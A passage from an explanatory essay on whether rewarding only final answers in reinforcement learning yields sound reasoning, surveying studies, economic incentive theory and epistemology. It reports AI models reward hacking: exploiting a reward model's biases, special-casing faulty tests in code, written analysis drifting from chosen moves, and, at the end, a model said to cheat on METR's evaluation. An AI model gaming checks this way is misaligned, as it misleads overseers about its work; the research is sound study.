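Other models and tasks gave broadly similar results. When Damani and colleagues trained on 15,000 mathematics problems instead, the penalty reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 on mathematics and from 0.49 to 0.25 on unfamiliar data. Accuracy on the unfamiliar data was slightly lower with the penalty (50.9% against 52.5%). With the newer Qwen3-8B, calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.36 to 0.23. Tan and colleagues tested three small models and also found that rewarding correctness alone generally produced the most overconfidence.

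### Well calibrated about a shortcut

Good calibration doesn't require a good method. A model that guesses among four options and always reports 25% confidence is perfectly calibrated. So is a model that picks the longest option, is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence. The second model's average reward is 0.81, the same as the sound method's, so the Brier reward doesn't favor either method.

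Kalai and colleagues give a more extreme example. A model that answers every question wrongly and outputs a confidence of 0 each time has no calibration error, while one that answers every question correctly with the same confidence has the largest possible error.

A model can even look well calibrated by accident. On CommonsenseQA, one of the unfamiliar datasets, all the versions that Damani and colleagues tested were right about 90% of the time. The correctness-trained model looked well calibrated there only because it reported 85–100% confidence in every answer on every dataset.

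If the shortcut works only 60% of the time on later questions and the model still states a confidence of 0.9, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points. Detecting this requires the right answers, and the gap doesn't necessarily mean that the model used a shortcut, since the new questions might just be harder.

*RL-ARC* (2026) builds on Damani and colleagues' work by having the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. This could help separate sound reasoning from a shortcut if the model's confidence in its reasoning is checked against something other than the final answer. If the final answer is the only check, a model that states 90% confidence in its shortcut will again score as well as one that reasons soundly.

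## What have experiments found when only the final answer is rewarded?

Outcome-only training favours a sound method over a shortcut only if the sound method gets more answers right, so we can't predict from theory alone how a trained model will reason. Researchers have to train one and examine the working behind its right answers. Some have found that the working improves along with the answers, while others have found that it gets worse. The findings depend heavily on what they compare the trained model with and on who or what judges its reasoning.

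### Right answers with faulty working

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, ran what they call the first comprehensive comparison of the two kinds of training on a language task. They worked at DeepMind with a model of 70 billion parameters, and used GSM8K, a collection of school maths word problems. They kept two kinds of error apart:

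- Final-answer error is the share of problems that the model gets wrong.
- Trace error is the share of its right answers whose written working contains a mistake.

The researchers were particularly interested in trace errors, where the answer is right but the working is bad, because they are hard to catch. An answer key is enough to identify wrong answers, but finding trace errors requires reading the working. Human annotators did this for 200 right answers from each model, comparing each solution with a reference solution and marking the first major mistake, if there was one.

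To train one model on outcomes, the researchers showed it five worked examples, had it write 96 solutions to each training problem, and retrained it on the solutions that reached the right answer. They trained another model to imitate the human solutions that come with GSM8K, so its training covered every step.

At test time, each model again wrote 96 solutions per problem. Uesato and colleagues either took the most common answer or used a reward model, a second model that scores solutions, to choose one. An outcome-trained reward model learns to predict whether the final answer will be right, while a process-trained one learns from human labels to predict whether the steps so far are correct.

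| How the model learned | How its answer was chosen | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| From outcomes | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| By imitation | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| From outcomes | Outcome-trained reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| By imitation | Outcome-trained reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| By imitation | Process-trained reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

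In the first two rows, the models get nearly the same number of problems right, but the outcome-trained model has much more faulty working behind its right answers. The exact figures are uncertain because the annotators often disagreed, but the outcome-trained model has the higher trace error whether we count only mistakes that both annotators saw (7.9% against 4.8%) or mistakes that either of them saw (31.7% against 18.0%).

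This shows that outcome training led to worse working than imitation did, but not that it made the working worse than before, because Uesato and colleagues didn't measure the starting model's trace error. Their closest test of this was to give the imitating model some outcome training as well. Its final-answer error fell from 22.3% to 20.2%, while its trace error rose from 11.4% to 12.1%, though that rise wasn't statistically significant.

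Here too, a mistake in the working needn't mean a lucky answer. In one problem, Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The outcome-trained model correctly calculates that he uses 6 masks a day and 12 in two days, but along the way it writes that he "goes out 6 face masks every day", which is nonsense but does the arithmetic no harm. (Uesato and colleagues picked this example because it was bad, so it may not be typical.)

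Uesato and colleagues trained a reward model only on whether final answers were right, yet its predictions agreed with human labels for individual steps 85% of the time and with the outcome labels only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognising a bad step is easier for the model than working out the answer. When they retrained the outcome-trained language model on the solutions this reward model scored highest, instead of on all solutions with right answers, its trace error fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. Outcome labels can therefore teach a reward model something about process, though the researchers warn that this may be specific to maths, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer.

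Sound reasoning steps also seemed to make it easier to identify which questions a system should decline. Uesato and colleagues let each system decline the 30% of questions on which its chosen solution had the lowest score. This cut the imitating model's final-answer error about fivefold, but the outcome-trained model's only about threefold. They think the scorer may detect doubtful answers better when it can rely on the steps, though they say this needs more investigation.

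### Choosing among many solutions

If two models get equally many answers right, an engineer who cares only about answers has no reason to pay for labelled steps. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI found such a reason, using models based on GPT-4 and testing them on MATH, a set of much harder problems.

"Let's Verify Step by Step" compared reward models but did no reinforcement learning on the model that wrote the solutions. For each test problem, a reward model picked one of many solutions, which counted as correct if its final answer was right. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to train the process reward model. It picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems. The outcome-trained reward model did only slightly better than taking the most common answer. On 234 questions from newer exams in maths, physics and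 chemistry, the process-trained model scored 72.9%, the outcome-trained model 63.8% and the most common answer 61.3%.

These two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the comparison wasn't a fair test of the labels. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the large process-trained model stood in for the human labellers, and everything except the labels stayed the same. They tried three kinds of label:

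- a label for each step, up to the first mistake
- one label for the whole solution, depending on whether the large model found any mistake in it
- one label for the whole solution, depending only on the final answer

Lightman and colleagues found that labelling each step worked best at every amount of data they tried. Judging the whole solution came second, and checking only the final answer came last. The gap between the last two is more informative here because both methods give one label per solution. They attribute this gap to solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, which answer-checking labels as good.

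They also suggest why Uesato and colleagues found so little difference in accuracy. A small amount of process supervision does about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, and their study had step labels for only 1,560 solutions.

However, Lightman and colleagues measured success only by final answers. Their result shows that attention to steps helps produce right answers, which is the kind of value a reliable method has under the swamping argument. It doesn't show whether the solutions with right answers were any sounder.

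### Why DeepSeek gave up on step rewards

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with outcome rewards instead of process supervision, although these studies had made process supervision look like the obvious way forward. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), the model began to reflect on its work and explore alternative approaches without seeing any examples of this. It also wrote reasoning that was hard to read and mixed different languages. Nothing in the reward favoured clarity, though unreadable reasoning can still be sound. DeepSeek dealt with these problems in R1 by alternating reinforcement learning with training on examples.

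They had tried process reward models early on. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which summarises their account, gives these reasons for dropping them:

- In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as a step.
- It is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.
- Using a model to score the steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and the scorer needs retraining.

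The first two are easy to overlook if we consider only examples like the pencil problem, which has two obvious steps. A scorer that penalises a model for trying an approach that fails, even when the model then abandons it for that reason, may discourage useful exploration.

The developers also encountered reward hacking with a reward model that scored helpfulness rather than steps. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the language model could exploit this reward model's biases, so its reward scores could rise while its performance on complex reasoning fell.

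"Inevitably" is still too strong. Uesato and colleagues retrained their imitating model on solutions in which a process-trained reward model had chosen each step, and the trace error fell to only 3.8%. But their training was brief compared with DeepSeek's, and longer training gives a model more chances to find a scorer's weaknesses.

### Fewer flaws, without any reward for steps

The best evidence that outcome training can improve reasoning comes from *Beyond Correctness*, a 2025 paper that Ye, Yu and colleagues, mostly from Amazon, wrote to show the limits of such training. Their concern is that a model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning, as in this example. Four coins should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams, but one is counterfeit and has the wrong weight. The task is to work out how many weighings on a balance it takes to find the counterfeit. A model starts by weighing the two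 lightest coins against the two heaviest. The sides would weigh 3 and 8 grams even if every coin were genuine, so seeing the scale tip tells us almost nothing. The model still goes on to answer 2, which is correct.

To find out how often right answers come with flawed reasoning, the researchers took 2,000 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an openly available maths model, before any reinforcement learning. Claude, Anthropic's language model, judged the reasoning flawed in 26.28% of the right answers. The researchers then trained the model with GRPO, rewarding only final answers. Claude found flaws in only 8% of the trained model's right answers to test problems.

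Ye and colleagues write that rewarding outcomes doesn't reliably improve reasoning, but in their experiment the flaws seem to have become much rarer, falling from 26% to 8%. We would expect this from Wen and colleagues' theory when sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than flawed reasoning. The comparison is loose, because the two figures may come from different problems and, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge, Claude can miss subtle gaps in an argument, but the fall is still large.

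They also tried to improve on it by filtering the training examples. Their program generates more solutions than it needs, and a process reward model scores the steps. The program keeps the correct solutions with the highest average step scores. It also keeps some solutions with wrong answers, chosen either at random or for having the lowest step scores. Choosing the lowest scores removes solutions that were mostly sound. The model then trains on what is left, with a reward that still depends only on the final answer.

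The filter misses many flawed solutions. When it discarded the worse-scoring half of the solutions with right answers, it removed 65.88% of the flawed ones, while discarding half at random would remove about 50%. Using the filter would therefore reduce the flawed share from about 26% to about 18%.

After training with the filter, Claude found flaws in 6% of right answers, compared with 8% without it. Average accuracy on five sets of maths problems rose from 49.9% to 51.7%. Both gains are modest. Ye and colleagues report larger gains in the model's chance of reaching the right answer from each step, but a shortcut that usually works would also score well on that measure.

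They compared the filter with the more obvious approach of adding the average step score to the outcome reward. With the added scores, the model's solutions lost their variety and grew longer, filled with repetitive steps. Its accuracy fell to 47.3%, below that of the model trained on answers alone. For a smaller Llama model, accuracy was 15.7% with the added step scores and 23.6% without them.

It is easy to see how an average invites padding. A solution with three good steps and one bad one has an average score of 0.75. If the model adds six harmless restatements of what it has already said, the average rises to 0.9, although the bad step is still there. Padding does a solution much less good if the scorer only helps to choose training examples, because the reward itself never goes up. (Ye and colleagues' filter also discards right answers with too many steps.)

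### Better chess, worse analysis

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, found the opposite effect in chess. They chose chess because a program can check many of the claims a player makes about a position. They used two openly available models with about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output.

Each model first imitated 10,000 examples of analysis in a fixed format. For each candidate move, the analysis covers whether the move captures a piece or gives check, how play might continue, and how likely the player is to win. It ends with the move that has the best chance of winning. Some models then trained with GRPO, with a reward only for the quality of the chosen move. Others also received a reward for each claim that agreed with Stockfish, a powerful chess program, and for choosing the move that their own analysis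 favoured.

Stockfish also supplied the standard for judging the finished models. The win-rate error is the average gap, in percentage points, between the model's estimate of the chance of winning and Stockfish's. The last column gives the share of positions in which the model chose the move that came out best in its own analysis:

| Model and training | Found the best move | Win-rate error | Followed its own analysis |
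|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, imitation only | 21.2% | 31.0 | 96.1% |
| Qwen, then moves alone | 53.4% | 45.2 | 72.1% |
| Qwen, then moves and claims | 53.6% | 21.8 | 97.8% |
| Llama, imitation only | 21.5% | 34.6 | 97.8% |
| Llama, then moves alone | 54.1% | 73.2 | 31.2% |
| Llama, then moves and claims | 54.5% | 28.6 | 98.5% |

Rewarding only the moves more than doubled the models' success, but their written analysis became less accurate and often stopped matching the moves they chose. Also rewarding the claims in the analysis prevented this without making the moves less accurate.

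Some of the apparent damage may come from missing estimates. Kim and colleagues counted each required win rate that a model left out as an error of 100 percentage points, so a model that stopped writing its estimates would look very inaccurate. Some measures improved after training on moves alone. Both models considered more of Stockfish's preferred moves, and Qwen's accuracy in identifying checks rose from 65% to 94%, though its accuracy in identifying captures fell from 40% to 22%.

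The models found the best move more than half the time in positions with an average of 27 legal moves, which is too often to be guessing. If the moves improved while the written analysis deteriorated, the analysis probably didn't produce the moves. Uesato and colleagues had warned that a model's written reasoning doesn't necessarily represent its internal computation.

### When do better answers bring better reasoning?

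This may explain why Ye and colleagues' model improved while Kim and colleagues' models got worse. Outcome training favours a feature of the written reasoning only if that feature helps the model get right answers. In a long calculation, later steps often use earlier results, so a mistake tends to spoil the answer. But a chess model that can recognise a strong move can play it without accurately estimating the chance of winning.

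The experiments also started with different models. Ye and colleagues began with a model whose right answers often had flawed reasoning, so its reasoning had plenty of room to improve. Kim and colleagues began with models that had just learned to write orderly, consistent analysis, and rewarding only the moves did nothing to preserve those qualities. Uesato and colleagues expected maths to be unusually favourable to outcome training, since in other areas a bad process may help produce a highly rated result. For example, an assistant might manipulate users into giving it higher satisfaction ratings.

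Kim and colleagues' own maths experiment gave a mixed result. They trained Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, on GSM8K. After imitation training, it got 44.6% of the answers right, and 63.8% of its arithmetic claims were correct. Outcome training raised these figures to 76.0% and 65.8%. (Kim and colleagues write in their abstract that the arithmetic got worse, but their results show this slight improvement.) However, the share of final answers that matched the conclusion of the working fell from 82.1% to 62.1%.

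About 38% of the final answers didn't match the working, but only 24% were wrong. If these figures cover the same problems, the model gave the right answer on at least 14% of them after working that reached a different conclusion or none at all. Rewarding correct arithmetic and consistency as well raised the rates of each to 90.5% and 88.9%, with almost no change in accuracy.

Engineers can also have models include part of the justification in the answer. Sim, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards*, gave models a question and some documents, and rewarded them for correct statements, for citing documents that supported those statements, and for refusing to answer when the documents weren't enough. A separate language-inference model checked the citations. A combined score for correctness, citations and refusals rose by an average of 11.5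 points for models that reason before answering and 7.0 points for models that don't, though one small model without reasoning fell from 58.19 to 55.53 on one dataset.

Sim and colleagues didn't assess the reasoning the models wrote before their answers, so their results aren't evidence that the reasoning became sounder. But a good citation gives the reader something to check, and a lucky guess will often lack one.

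### When rewarding the process backfires

Step rewards can raise accuracy while making the reasoning worse. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* describes training Qwen2.5-0.5B, another very small model, on GSM8K with several blends of the two signals. A step earned credit if its result matched a calculation in the reference solution, and there was a penalty for writing far too many steps. The table gives accuracy on the full test of 1,319 questions, and the share of solutions with valid working on a smaller set of 45:

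| Reward | Right answers | Valid working |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.1% | 56% |
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% |
| Process only | 63.7% | 22% |
| Nine parts process, one part outcome | 61.1% | 60% |

The process reward produced the most correct answers but the least valid working. These figures contradict the paper's abstract, which says that process-only training produced sounder steps. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model used to classify the mistakes, often found contradictions in the process-only model's solutions. Those solutions also differed most in length from the reference solutions, by 6.5 steps on average, compared with 3.6 for the outcome-only model. Matching individual calculations evidently did little to make the steps form a coherent solution.

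The process-only model may have got more answers right because it received partial credit, which helps a small model that rarely gets a whole solution right at first. Also, the last calculation in a reference solution is usually the answer, so the "process-only" reward would have included some information about outcomes.

These results come from one training run for each reward. On 45 questions, 40% is 18 valid solutions and 22% is 10, so some of the difference could be chance. It also isn't obvious why putting just a tenth of the weight on outcomes should raise valid working from 22% to 60%, so I wouldn't rely much on these figures until someone repeats the experiment.

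A language model can judge whether steps fit together, which matching numbers can't do, but it can be taken in by style. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, as the judge of its chess analysis. GPT-4o-mini scored the relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency of each piece of reasoning, and these scores counted towards the reward along with the move. Two other language models then scored the results on the same qualities, from 1 to 5:

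| What training rewarded | GPT-4o's score | Gemini 3 Flash's score |
|---|---|---|
| Moves alone | 2.71 | 2.71 |
| Moves and GPT-4o-mini's opinion | 2.25 | 2.65 |
| Moves and claims checked against Stockfish | 3.42 | 3.50 |

By these scores, rewarding reasoning that GPT-4o-mini rated highly produced slightly worse reasoning than not rewarding the reasoning at all. Kim and colleagues noticed that the trained model had started thinking out loud in an informal style. They suggest that GPT-4o-mini may have rewarded self-questioning because it looks like careful thought, whether or not the claims about the position were true.

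The scores in the table also come from language models, which might be fooled too. The instructions for scoring counted specific evidence, such as win rates, as a sign of clarity, and the models rewarded for checked claims had learned to cite such evidence, which may exaggerate their lead. On the other hand, one person's ratings of 50 pieces of reasoning agreed fairly well with those of another judge, Claude Opus 4.6, with rank correlations between 0.69 and 0.89. But even a judge that rates ordinary reasoning accurately can fail as a reward, because training steers the model towards whatever the judge overrates.

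Checking claims against Stockfish avoids this problem but works only where something like Stockfish exists. It also requires someone to decide in advance which claims matter.

### Judging whole proofs

A program can check the answer to a problem that asks for a number. But a problem that asks for a proof already states the conclusion, so a model can end with the right statement no matter what argument it gives. Scoring a proof therefore requires assessing the argument, which makes the choice of judge hard to avoid.

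This is one reason DeepSeek's researchers moved to judging whole proofs in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025). Kim and colleagues cite the paper for the point that outcome rewards can be high even when the reasoning is flawed. Judging a whole proof also removes the need to divide it into steps and score each one, a task that had troubled R1's developers. Reward hacking is still a danger, because a model that judges proofs can have blind spots, as can one that judges steps.

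A theorem prover, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language, is much harder to fool. Kim and colleagues point to 2026 work by Luoxin Chen, Yichi Zhou and Huishuai Zhang, who train models to express their reasoning in a formal language so that such a program can verify it. But most everyday reasoning, like Kim and colleagues' own chess analysis, has no natural translation into a formal language.

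### Learning to cheat from honest answers

A model can learn something bad from the reasoning that precedes its training answers, even when every answer is right and honestly obtained. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal et al., 2025) demonstrated this using programming problems in which some of the tests were wrong. A model could hack such a problem by writing code that treated the faulty test as a special case, which let it pass without solving the problem properly.

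Azarbal and co-authors began with a prompt that encouraged GPT-4o-mini to hack. They sampled ten solutions to each problem, picked one without a hack where they could, and used a language model to filter out any remaining hacks. One of them also checked many of the solutions by hand and removed two or three hacks that the filter had missed. This left 146 honest solutions with their reasoning. They then trained models on these solutions without the prompt that had encouraged hacking.

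GPT-4o hacked more after this training than before, even though the training data contained only honest solutions. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already hacked often, hacked less. But all the models hacked more than when the original prompt was kept during training.

The reasoning in the solutions probably explains this. Half of the 146 solutions mentioned a test in their reasoning, and 32% stated an intention to pass the tests. The model that wrote them thought about the tests, as its prompt encouraged, before writing honest code. Other models trained on the whole solutions learned to think about the tests too, but they didn't always go on to write honest code. For a model that already hacked most of the time, seeing so many examples of honest code may have mattered more than the reasoning about tests.

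The effect isn't entirely due to what the reasoning says. Models can sometimes pick up a tendency from another model's output even when the text seems unrelated to it, and this may have contributed. But this transfer usually depends on the two models being closely related, and the researchers found some effect in every model they tried.

One reader also objected to the most striking claim from these experiments, that training on honest solutions produced nearly as much hacking as training on hacks. The reader argued that this comparison makes the honest solutions look worse than they are, because the models trained on hacks were trained with the prompt that asked for hacking and could have learned to hack only when asked.

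This was supervised training on fixed examples, not reinforcement learning, and the prompt was designed to make the model think about hacking, so the result can't tell us how often ordinary outcome-only training has this effect. But the same mechanism applies there. If a model considers cheating and then answers honestly, an outcome-only reward reinforces both the answer and the thought of cheating. A more direct test would be to train on the honest code without the reasoning and see whether the extra hacking disappears. Readers suggested this test, and the researchers agreed it would be valuable.

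## If the answers are right, why examine how they were reached?

Learning how the model reached a confirmed answer doesn't make that answer any more correct. If the school has 75 pencils left, you can rely on that number whether the model calculated properly or made two errors that cancelled out. But people seldom need a model for questions they have already answered. They check some of its answers to decide whether to rely on others they can't check, and then it matters a great deal whether the right answers came from a good method.

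### How many right answers are enough?

Suppose a model uses either a sound method that is right 90% of the time or a poor one that is right 50% of the time, and we begin by thinking the two equally likely. Each right answer multiplies the odds in favour of the sound method by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, as it did for the guides on the road to Larissa:

| Right answers in a row | Chance that the method is sound | Chance that the next answer is right |
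|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.997 | 0.90 |

A wrong answer divides the odds that the method is sound by five, so it outweighs two right answers but not three. After ten right answers and one wrong one, the probability that the method is sound is still 0.986. This case supports the view that only results matter, because ten or eleven questions are nearly enough to establish whether the method is sound without reading the working.

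If the poor method is instead a shortcut that is right 90% of the time on the test, such as choosing the longest option, each right answer multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.9 and each wrong answer multiplies them by 0.1/0.1. Both ratios are 1, so the odds are still even after a thousand questions. If the shortcut's accuracy falls to 50% in use while the other method stays at 90%, our expected accuracy is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 70%, although the model scored about 90% on the test. More questions of the same kind would make us surer of the test score but wouldn't help us tell which method the model uses.

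Reading the working can help when the score can't distinguish a sound method from a shortcut. Suppose a reviewer passes 90% of solutions from the sound method but only 20% of those from the shortcut. One clean review raises the probability that the method is sound from 0.5 to 0.82, and a second raises it to 0.95, if the reviewer's mistakes on the two solutions are independent. After both reviews, expected accuracy in use rises from 70% to 88%.

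An assessor could also write questions on which the longest option is always wrong. A single right answer would then show that the model doesn't always pick the longest option. But the assessor has to suspect that shortcut before she can write the questions, and she may need to look at the model's working to suspect it.

Two neural networks can produce the same output and still differ in important ways. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar and colleagues compared small networks that drew the same picture, such as a skull. One came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The other was trained in the ordinary way to reproduce the finished picture. In the bred network, changing a single connection could alter a meaningful feature, such as how far the skull's mouth was open. Similar changes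 to the trained network mostly distorted the picture. The bred network would therefore be much easier to adapt to a new drawing, although nobody could have told this from the original drawings. Kumar and colleagues suggest that large models may be disorganised in the same way as the trained network, but this remains a hypothesis.

### When is it worth looking past the outcome?

Economists have answered a similar question about pay. An employer can't see how hard a worker tries, and the outcome depends partly on luck. She could base his pay on the outcome alone, or also on an additional signal, such as a supervisor's report. Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, proved that using the additional signal can make both of them better off if, and only if, it carries information about the worker's effort that the outcome doesn't. Economists call this the informativeness principle.

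Let x be the outcome, y the further signal and a the worker's effort. The signal is useless exactly when the probability of seeing x and y together splits into two parts:

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) × h(x, a)

Effort appears only in the part that leaves out y. Once we know x, learning y therefore doesn't help us to work out a.

For example, a repairman earns more the longer a machine runs before it breaks down. Some breakdowns come from a part he doesn't control, so it is worth finding out which part failed. For the same running time, the best contract pays him more if the failure wasn't in one of his parts. By contrast, a driver's care might affect whether she has an accident but not how much damage it does, so the size of the damage gives her insurer no further information about her care. If the insurer is indifferent to risk, the best policy charges her a fixed amount per accident and covers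 the rest of the damage.

The principle applies even to noisy signals. Holmström shows that casual supervision has some value if it is free and what the supervisor observes depends at all on effort. But the result doesn't give the size of that value, and a real employer also has to pay the supervisor.

Once a model has given a right answer, a sound method has no further value as a means to that answer. Despite this swamping, the working is still useful to an assessor as evidence of which method the model used, because different methods can produce the same answer.

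We shouldn't conclude that engineers ought to reward the working during training. Holmström assumes that the worker dislikes risk, so pay that depends on luck is a burden to him and the employer has to compensate him for it. A worker who was indifferent to risk could simply take all the profits and losses himself, and he would then choose the right amount of effort without any supervision. The training described earlier maximises the average reward, which makes it indifferent to risk in the same sense. (The 1979 proof also relies on a technical shortcut that considers only small changes in effort. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) gives a more general condition that allows for large ones.)

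In Holmström's model, the employer already knows how hard the worker will try under a given contract. The best contract only looks as if she were inferring his effort from the results. Someone assessing an AI system doesn't know which method it uses, so she really does have to infer it.

A better reason to worry about rewarding outcomes comes from Holmström's later work on jobs with several tasks. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), he considers a measure that a worker can raise either by doing useful work or by manipulation. We can add some simple numbers. Let u be the amount of useful work and m the amount of manipulation, and suppose the employer values only u but can measure only u + m. Useful work costs the worker u²/2 and manipulation costs him m²/2. If she pays him p for each unit that she measures, he does p units of each. The value of the work minus his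 costs is then:

p − p²/2 − p²/2 = p − p²

At a pay rate of 1, this is zero, because the work and the manipulation together cost as much as the work is worth. The best rate is 1/2, which gives 1/4. If she could measure useful work separately, she could pay 1 for each unit of it and nothing for manipulation, which would double the value to 1/2. The example involves no luck, so the result doesn't depend on the worker's attitude to risk.

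Holmström's real-world examples include Atlanta schools under pressure to raise test scores. Investigators found cheating on a 2009 test at 44 of 56 schools and concluded that 178 teachers and principals had corrected pupils' answers. The corrected answers were right, but they were no longer good evidence of what the pupils knew.

### Judging a decision by how it turned out

People can also give too much weight to results. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man cannot work because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. The students gave this decision an average rating of 0.85 when the operation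 succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

Across seven such pairs, decisions that turned out well scored 0.70 higher on average than identical decisions that turned out badly. The students knew everything relevant that the decision-maker knew, including the probabilities, so the outcome gave them no further reason to think the decision good or bad.

Baron and Hershey think we should sometimes take results into account. A patient's death is some evidence that the physician decided badly if we don't know what she knew. We can also learn about probabilities from results. For example, you learn something about how many cards in a deck are red by drawing from it, unless you already know that the deck is an ordinary one and you replace each card you draw.

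When an assessor doesn't know how a model reaches its answers, it is reasonable to think better of the model's method after a run of right answers. Doing so is a mistake when the assessor already knows the method. Someone who has spotted both errors in the pencil solution has no reason to think better of the working because its answer, 75, is right.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart surgery case with 692 people. Each person saw only one version, so nobody could remember an earlier rating and repeat it:

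| Who decided | Operation succeeded | Operation failed |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 |

The difference is larger than in the original experiment, but the sizes are hard to compare because the design changed. This was also only one medical scenario. No group rated the decision without hearing the result, so we can't tell how much success raised the ratings and how much failure lowered them.

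It is also less clear that everyone failed by their own standards. Baron and Hershey reported that the students they asked thought results shouldn't count, but only 44 people in the replication said this. These 44 still rated the decision at 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure, which looks like a bias. Most of the others thought the result should count, with average answers above 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. They may have been wrong about that, but they weren't letting the result influence them against their own judgement.

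A sensible precaution would be to have reviewers mark a model's working before they learn whether its final answer was right. This won't always help, because a reviewer who follows the pencil problem can easily work out the answer herself.

### Is a good record enough?

Nobody can follow a large neural network's calculations in detail. Computational reliabilism holds that we can still be justified in believing the outputs of a process we don't understand, provided the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek set out this view for computer simulations in *Grounds for trust* (2019). They take up Goldman and Olsson's point that a reliable espresso machine makes your next cup more likely to be good. Pritchard objected that this point is about the machine and not the cup, but an assessor is choosing a machine, so the point is relevant to her choice.

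Computational reliabilists don't treat a high test score as sufficient evidence of reliability. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) lists three kinds of evidence that they look for:

- The algorithm is technically robust, which depends on how people designed, built and maintain it.
- It draws on established scientific theories or the judgement of experts.
- Different communities have come to accept it and its results through social processes.

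*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) adds that public debate and stress-testing keep claims of reliability open to challenge. On its account, a reliable process gives people good reasons to use its outputs, but further evidence can defeat those reasons.

The meaning of "reliable" also matters. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* describes the view as frequentist, meaning that an algorithm's reliability is how often it gets things right. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, prefers to treat reliability as a propensity, or tendency. On that reading, the longest-option shortcut is less reliable than a sound method with the same test score, because it tends to fail on questions where the longest option is wrong. But a test score can't reveal that tendency unless the test includes such questions.

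In *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, Vandenburgh (2023) argues that even lasting reliability isn't enough for knowledge. His main example is a program that detects Covid-19 from chest X-rays. Its positive and negative examples came from two collections, and it did extremely well on the test after learning to use differences between them, such as the amount of space above the patient's shoulders. Vandenburgh argues that even if such a program stayed accurate, its users wouldn't *know* that a patient had Covid, because the diagnosis would depend partly on how the patient happened to be positioned.

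He compares this to a legal puzzle about a bus crash. If one company runs 80% of the buses in a city, its bus probably caused the crash, but most people think a court would need better evidence than that to hold it liable. A model can also score well from statistics alone. If 2% of patients have a disease, a program that declares everyone healthy is right 98% of the time.

Vandenburgh's solution is to require safety, meaning that a belief couldn't easily have been false. We can test for this by changing the irrelevant features and keeping the important ones, or the reverse. If a program correctly identifies a gull over water but also calls a warbler in front of the same water a gull, its right answer about the gull wasn't safe. Researchers who studied the Covid program similarly combined healthy lungs with backgrounds from Covid patients' X-rays, and the program did worse on these images.

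Safety doesn't require a tidy process. Vandenburgh imagines a program that must report whether x is 0 or 1 and is also given an irrelevant number y, which can be 0 or 1 too. It calculates x + 0.3xy and reports 1 if the result is above 0.5. An assessor who saw it using y might become suspicious. But the program is never wrong, because the result is always 0 when x is 0 and either 1 or 1.3 when x is 1. Odd features inside a model are therefore only a reason to investigate further.

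Safety depends on how well a model handles the conditions it is likely to meet, not on whether it can withstand every possible trick. A program that mistakes SARS for Covid can give safe diagnoses where SARS is very rare. Vandenburgh thinks even its correct Covid diagnoses are unsafe in a hospital with many SARS patients, because the patient could easily have had SARS instead.

Vandenburgh's argument also relies on the idea that we should act on something, or stop inquiring into it, only when we know it. That seems too demanding. A doctor who is 90% sure of a diagnosis should often start treatment, and a hospital might reasonably use a fairly reliable program to decide who needs another test. Vandenburgh can allow the hospital's use, since he is concerned with believing a program's outputs without further inquiry.

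But an assessor can accept most of his advice about robustness without this idea. A bridge's safety no longer matters to someone who has crossed it, but it does matter to an assessor deciding whether to let people cross tomorrow. Similarly, a case that could easily have happened, such as a patient standing a little differently or having SARS, may be the next one to arrive.

A computational reliabilist could agree, and say that robustness matters because it affects how often the program will be right in use. The two views then disagree only about a program that relies on the wrong features but stays accurate. Vandenburgh would not trust such a program, but a reliabilist might. In practice, an assessor who has found a shortcut seldom has good reason to think it will keep working, so on both views she should usually look further.

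### Eleven hours or 270?

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, met this problem in June 2026 when it tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which the model succeeds half the time. The test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

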